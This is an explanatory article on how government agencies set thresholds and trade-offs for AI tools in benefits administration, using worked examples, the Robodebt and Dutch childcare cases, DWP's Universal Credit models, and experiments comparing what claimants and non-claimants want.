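# Calibrating AI in public services when the people affected and the general public want different things

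## What does an agency decide when it calibrates an AI system?

Many government agencies now use software to help work out who qualifies for benefits, how much each person should get and which claims to check. Some of this software applies fixed rules, and some uses machine learning, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 142 US federal agencies, 45% of which were using machine learning or planning to. Agencies can adjust how these systems behave, but people disagree about how they should, and those whose claims are processed this way often want something different from everyone else.

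Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses or is testing AI tools at several stages of a benefit claim. The department serves around 23 million people and paid out £309.5 billion in 2025-26, according to *DWP's approach to innovation*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. A tool called "online medical matching" helps staff decide applications for a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work, according to Big Issue's *Warning after DWP reveals how it uses AI to make decisions*. Another tool checks for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Applicants can ask for an advance, which they must repay, to live on until their first regular payment. A model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and staff review those that score above a threshold,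 according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. DWP is also testing a tool to help choose which existing claims staff should re-examine.

Somebody has to choose the settings of each tool. The threshold is the most obvious one. There is also the speed at which the agency pays or refuses, and the share of cases that a person looks at before anything happens. A less visible setting is what happens to the money in the meantime. DWP used to hold up claims during some of these checks and then stopped, a change that made the headline *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Calibration means choosing such settings to fit what people find acceptable. (Statisticians use the word for something else: making sure that of the cases to which a model gives a 20% probability, about 20% turn out positive.)

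### One thousand claims and two thresholds

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 new claims, of which 950 are correct and 50 come from people who are not entitled to the benefit. These numbers are invented but plausible. Overpayments made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending, rather than 8.5% of claims, in the year to March 2026, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

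Before the agency introduces the model, staff check every claim and each applicant waits ten days. Staff spot every wrong claim, but they also refuse one correct claim in ten because a document has gone missing or somebody has misread a rule. This results in 95 false rejections, where someone is refused a benefit they are entitled to.

Now a model gives each claim a score from 0 to 100. The agency pays claims below the threshold on the same day. Staff check the rest, still taking ten days and making mistakes at the same rate. With the threshold at 80, the model flags 60 claims, 30 wrong and 30 correct. At 50, it flags 200, 40 wrong and 160 correct. The agency could also refuse every flagged claim immediately, without a staff check. The last two rows of the table show the results of doing so.

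| Setting | Claims flagged | False rejections | Missed errors | Days of waiting saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check all claims | none | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 80, staff check flagged claims | 60 | 3 | 20 | 9,400 |
| Threshold 50, staff check flagged claims | 200 | 16 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Threshold 80, automatic refusal | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Threshold 50, automatic refusal | 200 | 160 | 10 | 10,000 |

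Consider the agency that keeps its staff and moves the threshold from 80 down to 50. It stops ten more wrong payments. In exchange it refuses 13 more people who were entitled, and makes 130 people with correct claims wait ten days each, or 1,300 days in all. Write *M* for the harm of one missed error, *F* for the harm of one false rejection and *D* for the harm of one day's wait. The lower threshold is worth having only if

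10*M* > 13*F* + 1,300*D*.

If a missed error is valued at £700 and a day's wait at £3, the left side is £7,000 and the waiting alone comes to £3,900, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if refusing an entitled person does less than about £240 of harm. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal can mean a missed rent payment will put *F* much higher and want the threshold at 80. Someone who cares mostly about public money may put it lower. Data cannot determine the right values, because *M*, *F* and *D* are judgements about how much different people's losses matter, and every threshold implies such judgements even if nobody wrote them down.

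Choosing the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes in total also means deciding how to weigh claimants' interests against taxpayers'. In the example, that threshold is 80, with 23 mistakes rather than 26. Adding the two kinds of mistake together treats wrongly refusing a family and overpaying one as equally bad, and it gives no weight to the time people wait. I doubt many claimants or taxpayers would choose that weighting if it were explained to them.

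Claimants and the public also share some interests. An overpaid claimant usually has to repay the money, so claimants have some reason to want honest mistakes caught early. A low threshold can also benefit claimants. The model in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* helps staff find messages in which a claimant may be at risk of harm and answer them sooner. A false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time, but a missed message could be far worse for the claimant, so claimants would presumably want that threshold to be low.

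Critics of welfare AI tend to have in mind automatic refusal at a threshold of 50, which is faster than staff but produces 160 false rejections where staff would have made 95. Accepting more wrong decisions in return for faster ones is a speed-accuracy trade-off, which Dong and colleagues presented to claimants and non-claimants in their experiments. An agency can use a model without making this trade-off. When staff check the flagged claims, decisions get faster and false rejections fall, but some wrong claims are approved.

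### Who has a stake, and why agencies ask the public

Claimants, the people the system makes or informs decisions about, bear the false rejections and most of the waiting. They are a sizeable minority. *Listen and learn* (Clegg, Judge and colleagues, 2026) estimates that from April 2026 about 26% of people below pension age live in households that receive Universal Credit. Other people may claim later, after a redundancy or an illness, so they have an interest in the system even if they have never used it. Taxpayers, including many claimants, pay for the missed errors.

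An agency's caseworkers receive whatever the model flags, so a lower threshold gives them a longer queue. Its managers are responsible for meeting targets. DWP, for example, has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31, so its managers have a reason that claimants lack to care about missed errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that staff and developers learn a lot about users' problems from the cases they see, but warn that a technical outlook may lead them to overrate some measures of performance.

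That is one argument for asking people outside the agency. Another is legitimacy. Voters and legislators shape the law under which these systems run, and a system that the public thinks unfair may not last. People who lose trust in one agency's AI also tend to lose trust in other agencies' AI, according to research that Dong and colleagues cite. And people who need a benefit may not apply for it if they fear a false accusation of fraud. Legitimacy and general trust are reasons to ask the whole public, but the risk that people won't apply is a reason to ask those who might claim, because a survey of everybody could easily miss that problem.

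### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The best-known failures show how large the harm of a wrong flag can become. Neither needed sophisticated AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work, which creates a false debt. The government left the person to disprove it. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people,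 and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

The agency's speed figures looked excellent in the same period. In its 2019-20 annual report, which Dong and colleagues quote, the agency said it had processed 1.3 million claims for unemployment benefit in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years. The figure covers new claims rather than the debts raised under Robodebt, but it suggests that agencies like to measure speed.

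In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often the full amount for a year and sometimes over a small paperwork mistake. It also used a risk model in which one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In December 2020 the government set compensation at a minimum of €30,000 for each recognised victim, and in January 2021 it resigned over the affair. The authorities have since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1 billion. In the worked example's terms, demanding full repayment greatly raised *F*, because a flag could leave a parent with a ruinous debt of tens of thousands of euros. The same threshold might have been tolerable if a flag had led only to a phone call.

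### What the UK department uses now

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups protected by equality law. Lilian Greenwood replied for the government on 22 October that DWP does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave none of the numbers (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

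The model for Universal Credit advances does look for fraud. It passes high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines the payment, and DWP apparently does not count this as referring a case "directly" for investigation. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the safeguards. The employee does not see the risk score or know that the model sent the case, and some control cases arrive in the same queue. A claimant whose request is declined can ask again, and the main Universal Credit claim goes ahead separately. Before DWP introduced the model and other targeted checks, every claimant had to attend an appointment before getting an advance, so the old system resembled the first row of the table.

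*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the same tool, covers the year to March 2025. It found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent requests as a random comparison sample. Staff also check a random sample of the requests that the model rates as low risk, to find errors it missed. When staff approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day.

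The burden fell more heavily on some groups. The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals. Staff declined about the same proportion of flagged requests in both groups, so non-UK nationals were also about 2.27 times as likely to be flagged needlessly, meaning that staff then approved the request. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, and flags on the older group were right only 0.58 times as often. DWP judged that concerns about discrimination were minimal but committed to retraining the model.

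The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, later accepted in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), partly on classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the citizens it protects face no greater risk of disadvantage. The first finding is compatible with the flagging rates, since other details of a claim can correlate with nationality. The second is harder to reconcile with them, unless one thinks a day's delay is too small to count as a disadvantage.

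The gains have been modest. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official, Schofield (2025) put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years. This came from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model had flagged them, or at most about £710 a request. The letter credits DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more. Outsiders cannot calculate how many legitimate requests the model flagged to find those 7,000, because DWP withholds how much it uses the model, saying the information could help fraudsters. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) counted 17 fields with redactions in the transparency record. He also reported a warning from Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, that government is bound to fail in this area without the public's trust.

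The newer model concerns people who already receive Universal Credit. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews look for awards that are too high or too low, as well as for fraud. DWP says that AI will only help to select cases and that staff will make all decisions. If so, staff will still decide whether an award is correct, whether to change it and whether there is evidence of fraud, but the model will influence whose award they examine.

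Being examined can itself do serious harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly from August 2024, although her doctor had warned the department that she was a suicide risk. An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints, and DWP apologised. The article does not link her case to AI, and one case is weak evidence of how most reviews go. Her first review lasted about eleven months, compared with a median delay of one day for a flagged advance. If reviews often affect people in anything like this way, *D* and *F* are much larger for the new model than for the old one, and a threshold that claimants would accept for advances could be far too low for reviews, even with staff making every decision.

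## How can an average hide what the affected group wants?

Agencies often summarize a survey as a pooled average, the mean of all the answers, so each group counts in proportion to its share of respondents. This works badly when a small group wants something different from a large one and the same setting applies to both.

In an invented example, a benefits agency could speed up its service by allowing more false rejections, so it asks 100 people how many extra false rejections per 100 claims they would accept. The 80 non-claimants would each accept 10, and the 20 claimants would each accept 2. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

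If the agency adopts 8.4, it misses what non-claimants want by 1.6 and what claimants want by 6.4, four times as far. Claimants probably mind more than four times as much, since most people barely mind a small departure from what they want but object strongly to a large one. A common model sets each person's loss equal to the square of the distance, so a non-claimant loses 2.56 and a claimant loses 40.96, or 16 times as much.

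The ratio does not depend on the 10 and the 2. Write *p* for the claimants' share of the sample, *c* for what claimants want and *n* for what non-claimants want. Then

average = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*n*.

The average is (1 − *p*) of the way from the claimants' answer to the non-claimants' answer, so a claimant is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as far from it as a non-claimant. If the two groups' answers move closer together, everyone's loss shrinks but the ratio stays the same. The table keeps the preferences at 10 and 2 and changes only the claimants' share, *p*.

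| Claimants' share | Average | Non-claimants' distance | Claimants' distance | Claimant's squared loss, as a multiple of a non-claimant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 26% | 7.9 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 8 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 5% | 9.6 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 361 |

The 26% row matches the estimated share of people below pension age who live in households on Universal Credit. The last row is a closer match for a benefit that few people claim, and the average in that row reflects almost entirely what non-claimants think.

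The average also depends on whom the researchers recruited. Dong and colleagues' American sample, drawn to match the population on age, sex and ethnicity, contained 20% claimants. Their British sample, which they deliberately balanced, contained 48%. With the same invented preferences, the average is 8.4 for the first mix and about 6.2 for the second.

A setting of 8.4 is defensible because it minimizes the 100 people's total loss, if each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from the setting they want. But claimants, a fifth of the people, bear four-fifths of that total. An agency that pictures its public as one average person who wants exactly 8.4 will not notice that anybody is unhappy, because that person would lose nothing.

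The same issue comes up when developers train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that such training applies a voting rule whether or not the developers meant to choose one. They warn of "minority erasure", in which rare but important preferences get smoothed away, and they describe maximising the average across types of user as a utilitarian choice. On this view, the system should respond to disagreement rather than treat it as noise.

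### When a small group is outvoted

In a straight vote between 10 and 2, the claimants lose by 80 to 20, and their preference has no effect on the result. The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, is also 10. The mean does respond to the claimants, but only slightly. If all of them moved from 2 to 0, it would fall from 8.4 to 8.0. An agency that replaced the mean with a majority vote because it sounded more democratic would leave the claimants worse off.

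Some public bodies have chosen to use the general public's preferences. NICE, which advises on which treatments England's health service should fund, has relied on values for different states of ill health from about 3,000 members of the public, who imagined being in them. *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences* (Devlin, Shah and Buckingham, 2017) gives the usual justification, that the public pays for the service and may need it one day. People who have a given illness affect these values only if they happen to be in the sample.

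An average can hide a concern that only a minority holds. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of a job-matching system, sorted participants into clusters by the measures of quality they cared about. Two clusters, with 89% of the participants, cared only about how well the system performed, while three small clusters were generally concerned with fairness. If, hypothetically, the large clusters gave fairness 0 out of 10 and the small ones gave it 8, the average would be 0.9, which looks like indifference even though one person in nine cares a great deal. The study grouped people by their answers rather than by whether the system would affect them, so it doesn't show what job applicants want.

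Being outvoted once may not matter much, because the same person may be in the majority on the next question. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the harm compounds for people who are in the minority on several questions. Suppose an agency makes three choices, each against the wishes of 20% of people. If people's views on the three choices are unrelated, about 90% of people are outvoted at most once, and fewer than 1% are outvoted all three times. If the same people are in the minority each time, 20% are outvoted all three times. Claimants could easily be that minority, since their circumstances affect their views on waiting times, fraud checks and appeals.

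### When the middle suits nobody

Averages can also hide what claimants want when the groups are equal in size, or when everyone asked is a claimant. If half of an agency's claimants want to apply online without an interview and the other half want a caseworker to spend 30 minutes going through the form with them, the average preference is a 15-minute interview. That is too short to sort out a complicated disability claim, and those who wanted to apply online would still have to attend an interview.

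If half of claimants want no interview and half want 30 minutes, the average preference is 15 minutes. An agency relying on that average would give everyone a 15-minute interview, even though every claimant would rather choose between no interview and the full half hour.

This problem also arises in economic models that treat all the consumers in an economy as one person. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes a numerical example by Michael Jerison in which a "representative" consumer buys what two consumers buy in total. The representative prefers one situation to another, but both consumers prefer the second. The representative matches their total purchases but is a poor guide to how well off each of them is.

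If an agency averages what claimants want and then works out which plan would suit someone with those average preferences, it can choose a plan that every claimant likes less than another. This cannot happen if claimants rate the actual plans, because a plan that every claimant scores higher also has a higher average score. So it is safer to show claimants the plans themselves.

The mean of a group's answers can be far from the typical answer. Devlin and colleagues reproduce the values that 443 people in Britain gave to one state of poor health, on a scale where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative numbers are worse than being dead. The answers clustered at −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean was 0.38, the median 0.50 and the most common answer 1.00. All three are correct summaries. The mean averages everyone's values, while the median is the value of the person in the middle,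 and Devlin and colleagues argue that choosing between them is an ethical decision that more data cannot settle.

Sometimes a service doesn't need a single answer for everyone. *Recognizing Preference Diversity* considers women with breast cancer who are medically alike but differ over whether to have only the tumour removed or the whole breast. It assumes that removing only the tumour costs more. Even if the public's average preferences justify paying for the costlier operation, it would seem unreasonable to refuse the cheaper one to a woman who wants it. Interviews can likewise be left to individual choice, but a fraud threshold can't, because nobody would let applicants choose how closely they are checked.

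### When people have different amounts at stake

In the 80/20 example, a distance of 1.6 for a non-claimant means that other people's claims move a little more slowly than they would like, while a distance of 6.4 for a claimant means a higher chance of being refused money for rent. The formula counts each point of distance equally for both groups.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a stricter fraud check saves each non-claimant £2 a year in tax and costs each claimant an average of £50 a year, after counting wrongful refusals and delays. If 80% of people are non-claimants and everybody votes for their own interest, 80% approve. Yet for every 100 people, the 80 non-claimants save £160 in total and the 20 claimants lose £1,000. The approval figure accurately measures how many people gain, but not how much people gain or lose.

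Asking people how strongly they feel helps only if the scale extends far enough to record their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who would find a change disastrous and someone who merely dislikes it a lot may both answer 0. The health survey had this problem because its designers did not allow values below −1. Devlin and colleagues think some of the many people who answered −1 would probably have given a lower value if they could.

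Open-ended scales have the opposite trouble, because a few people can dominate the mean. A 1985 study, which Devlin and colleagues discuss, asked people how much they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death and calculated the implied value of preventing one death. The mean was £1.43 million and the median £500,000. The researchers worried that using the mean would let a minority with very high values decide for an unwilling majority. Claimants might welcome using the mean if they were that minority. But what people say they would pay depends partly on their income, so a survey that measured stakes in pounds would probably understate how much a refusal matters to somebody with no savings.

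### When groups agree overall but weigh features differently

Two groups can be equally satisfied with the present system and still want opposite changes to it. An agency may therefore be wrong to pool the answers of claimants and non-claimants just because both groups give its service the same approval rating.

Suppose both groups rate the present system at 60 out of 100. Each week saved would raise approval by 4 points among non-claimants and 2 among claimants. Each extra false rejection per 100 claims would lower it by 2 points in both groups. The agency is considering two changes:

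| Change | Non-claimants | Claimants | Pooled average (80/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks faster, five more false rejections | +6 | −2 | +4.4 |
| One week slower, three fewer false rejections | +2 | +4 | +2.4 |

The pooled average favours the first change, which leaves claimants less satisfied than they are today, even though the second would please both groups. Breaking the original approval rating down by group would not have revealed the problem, because both groups answered 60. The agency needs to know how much weight each group gives to each feature. The weights in this example are invented but have some basis in evidence. Dong and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between options whose features vary at random, and found that claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave accuracy nearly as much.

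Pooling the weights can mislead even when they come from a conjoint experiment. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the standard pooled result can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly prefer machine-written decision letters and are 5 percentage points more likely to choose a system that uses them. The other 40 strongly prefer letters written by a caseworker and are 30 points less likely to choose a system with machine-written ones. The pooled effect is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 30 = −9 points, so machine-written letters look unpopular although most people prefer them. The pooled effect correctly measures how the feature changes a system's share of the choices, but not how many people like the feature, and a minority with strong views can determine whether it is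 positive or negative.

### When averaging does no harm

If claimants and non-claimants want the same thing, the average shows what both groups want. This isn't rare. For example, both groups presumably want the agency to stop losing documents.

Averaging is also safe when every group ranks the available options in the same order, even if they disagree about how much better one is than another. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, lowering the fraud threshold from 80 to 50 was worthwhile only if a false rejection did less than about £240 of harm. If non-claimants estimate the harm at £500 and claimants at £2,000, the average is £800. All three figures are above £240, so they all support keeping the threshold at 80. If non-claimants estimate it at £100 and claimants at £600, the average is £200, and the agency lowers the threshold against the claimants' wishes. The two groups' estimates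 are closer together in the second case, but the difference matters more because they fall on opposite sides of £240.

Jackson and Yariv (2020), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that one imaginary person can stand in for a whole population, in the economists' sense, only under strict conditions. Each person's satisfaction must change at a constant rate with what they receive, so that the thirtieth day of waiting for money is no worse than the first. Differences between people, such as patience, may raise or lower their satisfaction but must not change how much an extra day matters to them. People would then differ in how satisfied they are but not in what they want, but neither condition holds for someone living on their last £50.

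A third harmless case is a difference that is small compared with the costs at issue. Suppose non-claimants would accept 10 extra false rejections per 100 claims and claimants would accept 9.5. The average is 9.9, only 0.4 above the claimants' figure. In an agency with 100,000 claims a year, that is 400 people. If each wrongful refusal does £500 of harm, the difference does £200,000 of harm a year, and the agency might reasonably keep the average if getting closer to the claimants' figure would cost £1 million in extra staff. If each does £5,000 of harm, the total is £2 million and the extra staff are worth paying for. Whether a difference is small therefore depends on how much it harms people, and a half-point gap on a survey may or may not be small in that sense.

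All of this assumes that the mix of people stays the same from one average to the next. If it changes, the pooled average can move in the opposite direction from the average of every group within it, which is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose an agency surveys 50 claimants and 50 non-claimants before it introduces a new tool. Average approval is 40 among claimants and 70 among non-claimants, so the pooled average is 55. A year later it surveys 10 claimants and 90 non-claimants. Approval has fallen to 35 among claimants and 65 among non-claimants, but the pooled average has risen to 62. This could happen without anyone manipulating the survey if the tool discourages people from claiming. Keeping each group's weight the same in both years corrects the error, but the views of people who gave up claiming are still missing.

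Comparing districts can also mislead. If approval of the tool is higher in districts with many claimants than in districts with few, the extra approval may come from the claimants' neighbours rather than from the claimants themselves. Drawing conclusions about individuals from area averages is known as the ecological fallacy, and an agency that has only district-level results should not use them to guess what claimants think.

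### Averages within the affected group

Reporting claimants separately solves only part of the problem, because their figure of 2 is also an average. It could mean that every claimant would accept 2 extra false rejections, or that four in five would accept none while the fifth, who has no savings and cannot wait for a decision, would accept 10. In the second case, a setting of 2 would be too high for most claimants and much too low for those who most need a quick decision.

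Real answers vary a great deal within each group, so the invented example, in which everybody in a group agrees, greatly exaggerates how well the label "claimant" predicts a person's view. In their British experiment, Dong and colleagues asked people to say, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they would rather have an AI program or a public servant decide a claim. When the two were equally fast and accurate, the standard deviation of the answers was 28.7 points. The average gap between claimants and non-claimants, across all versions of the question, was 5.7 points. If the spread is similar throughout, knowing whether somebody is a claimant accounts for only about 1% of the variation in answers, and a randomly chosen claimant would be warier of AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant perhaps 56% of the time.

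The gap between the group averages can still matter, because the agency applies one setting to every claimant. But these figures are no evidence that claimants all want the same thing. Dong and colleagues also looked for distinct types of respondent who trade speed against accuracy in different ways, and no particular number of types fitted the data clearly better than the others. So people's views may be spread along a range rather than divided into camps, in which case an average is less misleading than it would be for two camps far apart.

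An agency deciding how finely to divide its claimants can use a distinction from health economics. Espinoza, Manca and colleagues (2014), in *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis*, separate the value of revealing subgroup differences with the evidence already available from the value of collecting more evidence. Breaking down an existing survey has little value unless it might change a decision, and even then the agency will often have asked too few people to tell. A representative sample of 1,000 people, 20% of them claimants, contains 200 claimants. If one in five of those cannot wait for a decision, that leaves 40 people, and a percentage based on 40 answers has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

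## What did the experiments with benefit claimants find?

A representative survey usually includes too few claimants to show much about what they want. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in two of their three experiments by recruiting about as many claimants as non-claimants. The experiments, published in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, involved 3,249 people in the US and the UK. They are the most direct evidence so far on whether claimants and non-claimants want different things from welfare AI.

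| Study | Date | People | Claimants | Task | Wait if staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US representative sample | February 2022 | 987 | 20% | Rate an AI program against a public servant, 36 times | 8 weeks |
| UK Universal Credit sample | September 2022 | 1,462 | 48% | Rate an AI program against a public servant, 20 times | 4 weeks |
| US conjoint experiment | December 2024 | 800 | 50% | Choose between two AI programs, 30 times | 40 working days |

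In each study, about half of the participants, chosen at random, answered from their own point of view, and the rest answered from the other group's. The findings about people's own preferences therefore come from 1,647 people, including only about 106 claimants in the first study.

All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Claimants who struggle with online forms may have the most to fear from an automated system, but they were unlikely to be in the sample. Leaving them out would make the gap between claimants and non-claimants look too small. But the panel also leaves out non-claimants who dislike computers, which would make the gap look too large, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

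### A faster decision or a more accurate one

In the first study, participants considered a benefit application that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide. An AI program would decide it one to six weeks sooner, but with 5% to 30% more false rejections. Participants rated each of the 36 combinations of six speeds and six error levels from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program").

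People cared about both speed and errors. On average, a decision one week faster made up for 2.4 percentage points more false rejections. Dong and colleagues based this exchange rate on a regression, which estimates how far the ratings move when the speed or the error level changes. The coefficients were 0.19 for speed and 0.40 for errors, ignoring the signs. They appear to be standardised, meaning that each one measures the effect of a change of one standard deviation rather than one week or one percentage point. The six speeds have a standard deviation of 1.71 weeks and the six error levels have one of 8.54 points, so

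effect of one week = 0.19 ÷ 1.71 = 0.111

effect of one point = 0.40 ÷ 8.54 = 0.047

exchange rate = 0.111 ÷ 0.047 = 2.4 points per week.

The British study asked about Universal Credit. Staff would take four weeks, while the AI program would be up to three weeks faster but make up to 20% more false rejections. The coefficients were 0.34 for speed and 0.44 for false rejections. With four speeds and five error levels, the standard deviations are 1.12 weeks and 7.07 percentage points. The same calculation then shows that being one week faster offsets 4.9 percentage points more false rejections, which Dong and colleagues report as 5.

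The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would value a week less than 5 points of accuracy, but it failed. British participants may have valued a week more than Americans did because it was a quarter of their four-week wait, compared with an eighth of the American one. Per 1% of the wait saved, the two exchange rates are almost identical, at 0.19 points in the American study (2.4 ÷ 12.5) and 0.20 in the British one (4.9 ÷ 25). This match could be due to chance, but an agency should be wary of applying a figure "per week" to a benefit with a different waiting time.

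An exchange rate also doesn't show that people would accept the AI program. When it was exactly as fast and accurate as staff, British participants gave it an average rating of 45.4, which means they slightly preferred a public servant. If ratings varied about as much in the other versions of the question, being a week faster raised the program's rating by about 9 points, and each extra percentage point of false rejections lowered it by nearly 2. A program one week faster would then score about 54, and a little over 2 percentage points of extra errors would bring it back to 50. An agency that relied on the exchange rate of 5 and accepted 5 percentage points of extra errors for that week would end up with a system that people on average liked less than the old one.

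### What "5% more false rejections" means

Suppose staff wrongly reject 10 of every 100 people who are entitled to a benefit. "5% more false rejections" could mean 15 in 100, if the reader adds 5 percentage points, or 10.5 in 100, if the reader increases the 10 by 5%. Dong and colleagues treat the figures as percentage points, but they report no baseline error rate for the first two studies, so participants may have read the figures either way.

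In an agency with 100,000 entitled applicants, an exchange rate of 2.4 would mean 2,400 more wrongful refusals for each week saved under the first reading, and 240 under the second. An agency can't use the number to set an error rate until researchers know which reading people had in mind. The comparison between claimants and non-claimants is safer because both groups saw the same figures, though it depends on both having understood them the same way.

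The third study removed the ambiguity by setting the staff's false rejection rate at 30% and telling participants that a "10% higher chance" meant 33%, the second reading. Dong and colleagues found it hard to establish a realistic rate and chose one that matched what the public commonly believes. Real agencies may do much better or worse.

Participants in the third study accepted about 0.2% more errors, in this relative sense, for each 1% cut in the wait. The first two studies gave almost the same number. Participants in those studies may therefore have read the percentages as relative too, or reacted to the numbers without working out how many applicants they represented. Either way, the third study is the best guide to how many wrongful refusals people would accept.

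### How far apart the groups were

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the first US study and 5.7 points in the British one. They were less willing in all 56 trade-offs, with gaps ranging from 0.3 to 12.8 points in the US and from 0.1 to 8.7 in the UK. The published confidence intervals correspond to an average gap of roughly 1 to 11 points in the US and 3 to 8 in the UK, so the British estimate is more precise.

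These gaps are small compared with the spread of answers within each group. Dong and colleagues had predicted that they would find distinct types of respondent, but that prediction also failed.

The US gap was largest, at about 13 points, when the AI program was only slightly faster than staff and made only a few more errors. This suggests that claimants are warier of AI itself, whatever its error rate. When the program makes many more errors, almost everyone wants a public servant, so the groups can't differ as much. Dong and colleagues give no separate exchange rates for claimants and non-claimants in the first two studies. The results therefore show that claimants are less keen on AI, but not that they would accept fewer extra errors for each week saved.

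The two groups probably also differ in income, health and education, which could account for some of the gap. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, says the researchers took such factors into account but doesn't give the gap that remained. An agency that only wants to know what its claimants would accept has little need to know why the groups differ, but it would need to know this to predict whether people who lose their jobs and start claiming will change their minds.

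Both studies date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and attitudes to AI may have changed a great deal since. The third study is newer, but it asked people to choose between two AI programs, so it can't show whether claimants are still warier of AI than of staff.

The task also differs from how DWP says it uses AI. Participants chose whether a public servant or an AI program should handle an application, whereas DWP's tools pick out cases for staff to decide. Dong and colleagues make clear that they don't think AI always makes more mistakes than staff, but the AI program in their experiments was never more accurate, so their results can't show how much claimants would like a more accurate system.

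### Choosing between two AI programs

Dong and colleagues collected the data for the third study after submitting the paper. Each participant saw 30 pairs of AI programs and picked one from each pair. The programs cut the 40-day wait by 0–50% and raised the chance of a false rejection by 0–50%. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change altered the chance that a participant picked a program, compared with no change in that feature.

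| Size of change | Shorter wait: claimants | Shorter wait: non-claimants | More false rejections: claimants | More false rejections: non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | +6 | −12 | −11 |
| 20% | +5 | +9 | −25 | −26 |
| 30% | +7 | +12 | −35 | −39 |
| 40% | +7 | +16 | −48 | −53 |
| 50% | +11 | +19 | −58 | −64 |

For the same percentage change, errors mattered much more than speed to both groups. Halving the wait made a program 11 points more popular with claimants, but a 10% rise in false rejections cancelled out that gain. Among non-claimants, halving the wait raised support by 19 points, and the same rise in errors reduced it by only 11. An agency that made both changes, saving 20 working days but raising false rejections from 30 to 33 in 100, would therefore please non-claimants and leave claimants roughly indifferent.

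Overall, claimants would accept 0.2% more errors for each 1% cut in the wait, and non-claimants would accept 0.3% more. To halve the wait, claimants would accept 10% more errors and non-claimants 15% more, or 3 and 4.5 additional wrongful refusals per 100 entitled people. If 100,000 entitled people apply each year, non-claimants would accept 1,500 more wrongful refusals a year than claimants would.

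Claimants and non-claimants differed mainly over speed, which mattered about half as much to claimants. Claimants were also about 9% less sensitive to errors, and this difference was statistically significant at the three highest error levels. A smaller increase in errors is enough to put claimants off because they value speed less, not because they care more about errors.

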